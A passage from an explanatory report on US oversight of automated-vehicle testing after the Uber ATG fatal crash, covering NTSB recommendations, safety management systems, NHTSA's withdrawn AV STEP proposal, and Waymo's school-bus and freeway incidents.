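The Keolis statement is also a problem for the NTSB's first recommendation, H-19-47. Keolis made it in a declaration that federal law requires from anyone importing a vehicle, not in a voluntary self-assessment, so making reports mandatory would not have improved the statement. If NHTSA had adopted H-19-47 alone, it would have collected more such statements from more companies. The value of requiring reports therefore depends on someone evaluating them, as H-19-48 recommended.

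Even then, an evaluator who only read the Keolis declaration might have approved it, since it contained the right commitments. To find the problem, the evaluator would have had to ask where the controller was during a trip or inspect the vehicle. H-19-48 called for evaluating reports and did not mention inspecting vehicles.

### The industry's case

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), whose members made nearly 99 per cent of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, sided with NHTSA in comments dated 1 April 2021. It wanted the safety self-assessments to stay voluntary and called the approach "highly effective". Nearly 30 developers had published one by then, up from 16 in late 2019, and the Alliance said that many contained detailed descriptions of safety engineering and testing. But the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says that many lack meaningful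 safety or technical information because NHTSA does not evaluate them.

More broadly, the Alliance argued that it was too early to set a standard. Federal law requires a vehicle safety standard to be practicable and objective and to meet a need for safety. Automated vehicles were still in development, so there was little road data to establish that need or to guide the choice of what to measure. A premature standard could lock in one technology, or constrain the wrong aspect of performance while missing a critical one, and so delay vehicles that might save lives. Mistakes would also be slow to correct, because a new standard takes many years to write.

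These objections are serious when applied to a driving test for automated vehicles, but much weaker against a duty to describe how a company protects the public during testing, because that duty would not dictate any sensor or software design. The board also did not have to wait for data from finished vehicles to establish a need, because Herzberg died in a test. The Alliance accepted compulsory reporting in other circumstances. It proposed a federal pilot programme in which companies would have to share safety information in return for permission to deploy vehicles, and it supported reporting by companies that receive exemptions from existing standards.

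The Alliance also pointed out that NHTSA could still investigate defects, which may lead to recalls. In his February letter, Sumwalt had already repeated his objection to waiting for problems to occur. He also noted that Uber ATG had broken no federal vehicle standard by switching off Volvo's emergency braking, because no standard required a minimum level of collision avoidance.

### Uber's second report and Sumwalt's last year

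Uber went further than NHTSA required. Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that the company filed an expanded self-assessment on 28 August 2020 and promised to publish more safety information. He described it as Uber's first major attempt to answer criticism since the board's findings. Uber had filed its first self-assessment more than seven months after the crash. It disclosed more under the voluntary system only after a death and a federal investigation, neither of which most developers had faced.

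Uber ATG was also the developer whose views on safety sounded most like Sumwalt's. Christopher SanGiovanni, its director of organisational safety, sat on the symposium panel with Becic and described an SMS modelled on aviation's. He said it went beyond engineering to "the risk of the entire enterprise we are putting on the road", including how well operators did their job and how the organisation affected safety. He admitted that examining a company's underlying assumptions and values was "really difficult". FreightWaves reported that the company had implemented the system, but the NTSB still listed that recommendation as open in February 2021, and Uber had earlier expected the work to last until 2024.

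Sumwalt's February letter argued at length for managing risk in road tests. It mentioned a safety management system only in the attached list of recommendations, in the request to Uber ATG, and did not repeat his appeal to other developers. NHTSA was unwilling even to collect reports from every developer, and Sumwalt used the letter to press for it to do so and for someone to evaluate the reports. He left the board later that year.

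## What developers and regulators have adopted, 2021 to 2026

Uber sold its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) to Aurora, a developer of automated trucks and cars, in January 2021, about three years before it had expected to finish its safety management system (SMS). The NTSB had recommended that Uber ATG complete the system (H-19-52), and it still closed the recommendation with the grade "Exceeds Recommended Action". Sumwalt explained the grade in an interview that Aurora (2021) published on 17 June, while he was still chairman. He said only five other highway recommendations had received it since 2010.

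The NTSB's website gives the request's closing date as 26 April 2024, but the year is almost certainly wrong. The board listed the request as open on 1 February 2021, and Sumwalt was discussing its closure four months later, so the correct date is probably 26 April 2021.

Sumwalt said that Uber ATG had worked closely with regulators, set up a safety management system and promoted the idea to the rest of the industry. He did not say how much of the system was running. The NTSB grades a company's response to a recommendation without having to show that testing became safer.

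In the same interview, Sumwalt said automated vehicles could "change the world, literally" by removing some human error, if companies developed and deployed them properly. He again credited SMS for the airlines' safety record.

### What Aurora says it does

Nat Beuse, who had overseen vehicle safety research at NHTSA, ran safety at Uber ATG and then at Aurora. Beuse (2022) told a House subcommittee that Aurora was building an SMS with the chief executive as the accountable executive, a board to review safety risks and a way for any employee to report a concern. Aurora's trucks were then hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with an operator and a co-pilot in the cab. Uber ATG had removed the second person from its test vehicles a few months before the Tempe crash.

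Aurora also published the framework for its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case is meant to show that the vehicle is ready, while an SMS governs how the company makes decisions. Aurora divides its main claim into five: the vehicle drives proficiently, fails safely, keeps improving, withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and deserves trust. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that the company tracks safety indicators to catch problems before they spread.

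The safety process Beuse described is much more than Uber ATG had in 2018, but it is Aurora's own account. He called an SMS "auditable" and listed the outside experts on Aurora's Safety Advisory Board, who advise the company but do not certify its system. Better evidence would include how many concerns employees reported, how long managers took to resolve them and how often the review board stopped a test. Beuse did not give these figures in his testimony.

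### Guidance from the industry

On 16 July 2021, some 20 months after Sumwalt's appeal, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published guidance on adapting a safety management system to road testing. AVSC (2021) covers Levels 4 and 5, at which a vehicle can drive itself, at least within set conditions, without relying on a person to take over. The guidance is not binding and offers information that developers "may" consider.

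Wichner, Wishart and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Safety Management System for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry*, write that the industry responded positively to calls for SMS from regulators and accident investigators. This suggests the NTSB had some influence but does not link the guidance to Sumwalt's 2019 speech. The lead author worked at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

The paper nevertheless criticizes the industry's guidance. The AVSC treats safety culture as a result of good management and says little about how to manage it, whereas the nuclear and chemical industries have defined what a healthy safety culture looks like. The FAA's SMS rule doesn't mention safety culture. These omissions matter because the NTSB traced all three of Uber ATG's contributing failures to culture. The AVSC also puts employees' safety reports under safety policy, although they are mainly used to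 identify hazards, which is part of safety risk management. Wichner and colleagues doubt that any company would skip safety reporting because of this, but they think such confusion makes an SMS harder to adopt in an industry that is new to it.

They also want the framework to cover more than one company. A robotaxi service may combine a carmaker, a software developer and a fleet operator, each with its own definition of safety. In Tempe, the vehicle had both Volvo's automatic emergency braking and Uber's software, and Uber ATG resolved the conflict between them by disabling Volvo's system whenever its own was driving.

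The paper's evidence that SMS works is mixed. American chemical manufacturers reported 189 process safety incidents in 2022, down from 282 in 2011, and credited safety management for some of the improvement. In public transit, reportable safety events rose from 389 to 512 per 100 million vehicle miles over roughly the same decade. The paper suggests that overlapping federal SMS requirements may have made matters worse for transit agencies. Neither trend separates the effect of an SMS from changes in equipment, traffic or reporting.

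### Cruise and the limits of reporting

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how a company can fail even when information reaches the right people. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Engineers hired by Cruise to review the crash found that the vehicle had misclassified the impact as a side collision.

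Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise also hired, examined how the company dealt with regulators afterwards. In January 2024 the firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, among other things. Many employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met the regulators the next day, but nobody made sure the officials understood what had happened. An SMS can help bad news reach executives, but whether they are candid about it depends on the safety culture.

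### AV STEP: an outside look at the SMS

NHTSA came closest to adopting Sumwalt's idea on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), or AV STEP, proposed a voluntary national programme for testing and commercial service. A company would have had to hire an independent assessor to review its safety case and SMS, and NHTSA would have used the report to decide whether to admit the company and on what terms.

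NHTSA did not prescribe a type of SMS, though it cited the AVSC's guidance as an example. It listed eight things for the assessor to check, including:

- whether leaders support safety in practice or quietly discourage employees from raising concerns
- whether the people responsible have enough resources and authority, taking account of fatigue, shift length and how many vehicles each person oversees
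- how the company investigates concerns from staff and the public
- how it decides whether to pause operations after an incident

An assessor who asked these questions at Uber ATG in early 2018 would have found many of the weaknesses the NTSB later described. The safety case review would also have covered how the company made sure a human backup was effective, which is close to the check on operator monitoring that the NTSB requested in H-19-48.

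The proposal also included rules to keep assessors independent. An assessor could not own part of the applicant, belong to it or charge a fee that depended on the result. The applicant would have had to disclose other assessments it had started, so that it could not secretly drop a critical one. Even so, admission would not have been "an assurance of safety", because NHTSA would have judged the applicant's processes and evidence without certifying the vehicle.

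In 2020 the agency declined to evaluate developers' self-assessments because there was no agreed way to do it. In its 2025 proposal, the agency acknowledged that the data and methods for a performance standard still did not exist. But it treated this as a reason to examine how companies manage safety in the meantime, which was essentially the NTSB's argument.

### Why NHTSA withdrew it

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, citing its reevaluation, the public comments and progress on other initiatives. According to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the agency had wanted to oversee a large share of automated driving but concluded that few companies would join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. Others objected to the independent assessor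 or disagreed about how to divide oversight between the federal government and the states.

The National Safety Council drew the opposite conclusion and asked NHTSA to make AV STEP mandatory. Low participation is a good reason to abandon a voluntary programme, but it is weak evidence about whether assessments would improve safety. Companies whose vehicles met existing standards could operate without joining AV STEP, so the main benefit of accepting its scrutiny was public credibility.

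NHTSA said it was pursuing AV STEP's goals in other ways, including easier exemptions from vehicle standards and a simplified crash-reporting order. Under AV STEP, the agency would have asked companies how they looked for problems before their vehicles reached the road, while crash reports help officials find problems afterward.

### Tests for the vehicle instead

NHTSA now plans to regulate how automated vehicles drive. In a Bloomberg interview republished by Claims Journal as *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends. He wanted manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. The law firm Sidley noted that the government's spring 2025 agenda placed the work at the pre-rule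 stage, and in July 2026 NHTSA had not yet asked for comments.

This approach addresses the industry's objection that self-assessments and audits are subjective. A vehicle could fail a test because it entered a construction zone, regardless of its maker's safety culture. But a test covers only the situations its designers choose, and Sumwalt had acknowledged in 2019 that such tests would be hard to devise. A test for finished vehicles would also do little to reduce the risk from an unfinished vehicle with an inattentive operator.

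Congress has not settled the matter either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), a discussion draft from January, would add a section on automated driving standards to federal law and encourage testing and deployment. In February, Farrah (2026), who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, asked senators to include a national framework in that year's surface transportation bill. In June, Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still treated automated vehicle legislation as pending.

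At the February hearing, law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued that no car is really driverless, because "the companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers", according to ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*. On this view, regulators should examine how the company behaves as well as how the car performs.

### What Europe and the states require

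The European Commission's regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to have a safety management system (SMS) and to document that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk throughout its life. The Commission requires this documentation because it considers such systems too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone. The regulation covers the approval of vehicles for the market, so it would not have applied to a test vehicle like Uber's. In November 2023, a United Nations working group was discussing how to interpret an SMS requirement for automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

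The Congressional Research Service (2026) found that US states had regulated automated vehicles in different ways, with limited guidance from NHTSA. California requires permits and can restrict both testing and commercial service. As of April 2026, Arizona had not given the NTSB a reply the board could grade, more than six years after the board asked the state to review test plans before letting companies test on public roads.

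| Measure | Status | What it asks of a company | Testing or commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA self-assessment | Voluntary | A report, which NHTSA does not evaluate | Both |
| AV STEP | Withdrawn in June 2026 | A safety case and an SMS, with an outside assessment of both | Both |
| NHTSA driving competencies | At an early stage in July 2026 | Passing performance tests | Mainly finished vehicles |
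| EU vehicle approval | In force | An SMS, safety documents and tests | Vehicles for the market |
| California permits | In force | State permission, which officials can restrict | Both |
| NTSB requests to Arizona | No graded reply by April 2026 | A risk plan, reviewed by experts before testing | Testing |

The NTSB remains critical of NHTSA. Jennifer Homendy, by then the board's chair, wrote in a letter to the federal truck safety regulator that NHTSA was "failing to provide the safeguards necessary" for low-risk testing (NTSB, 2023). She urged the truck regulator to consider the same recommendations for automated lorries. The NTSB's web page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated on 21 April 2026, still lists both H-19-47 and H-19-48 as "Open – Unacceptable Response".

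Sumwalt's broader cause still has a supporter on the board. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy praised Mike Graham, a pilot who had just become vice chairman, for promoting SMS in every mode of transport.

### School buses

In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to check, when evaluating developers' self-assessments, how well they had planned for school buses (H-20-10). This request was less prominent but gives a better idea of what such evaluations might achieve. NHTSA was not evaluating the self-assessments, and the board graded its response unacceptable too.

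On 12 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, passed a stopped school bus as students were boarding, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It was one of several such incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, wrote that Waymo's December 2025 recall had not fully fixed the problem. He expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told senators in February that the company had made many software changes and that performance had improved dramatically.

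The NTSB had identified the hazard years earlier. But as with the Las Vegas shuttle, an evaluator might not have found the fault by reading a plan, and would have needed results from tests with different kinds of roads and buses.

### Fewer crashes, and a freeway ban

The best recent evidence on outcomes favours Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless vehicles with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes per mile was 68 per cent lower. Its vehicles rear-ended others 91 per cent less often, and other drivers rear-ended them 40 per cent less often.

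Companies must report even minor automated vehicle crashes to the federal government, whereas the data on human drivers came from police records. To make the two comparable, the researchers read each description of a driverless crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This required judgement and depended on what companies had written. The method may be somewhat unfair to Waymo, because people do not report every crash they should to the police. The researchers said that reading each report by hand would become unsustainable as fleets grew.

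Four months later, on 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from every freeway in the state. *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) describes the incidents that led to the order. Three Waymo vehicles had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

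Waymo vehicles had already driven into planned freeway construction areas in Phoenix six times in April, and seven entered construction lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. The company paused freeway rides, recalled 3,871 driving systems and updated the software, then resumed the rides in late July. California officials said the November incidents showed that safety concerns remained. They will keep the ban until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

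The crash rate and the ban are consistent. Entering a closed lane puts road workers in serious danger, but it doesn't add to a crash count if no one is hit. Waymo had also opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so the study probably provides much less evidence about freeways than about city streets.

Neither result isolates the effect of an SMS. Waymo's low crash rate also reflects its sensors, software, maps and choice of routes, and the study did not compare companies with and without an SMS. An SMS would call for pausing service and changing the software, but the repeat incidents suggest that Waymo's checks on the fix were inadequate. They could also mean that the checks were reasonable and the problem was unusually hard.

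A better test would compare near misses and crashes at several developers before and after each adopted an SMS, allowing for differences in their software and where their vehicles drive. Federal rules require developers to report crashes, but not whether or when they adopted an SMS.
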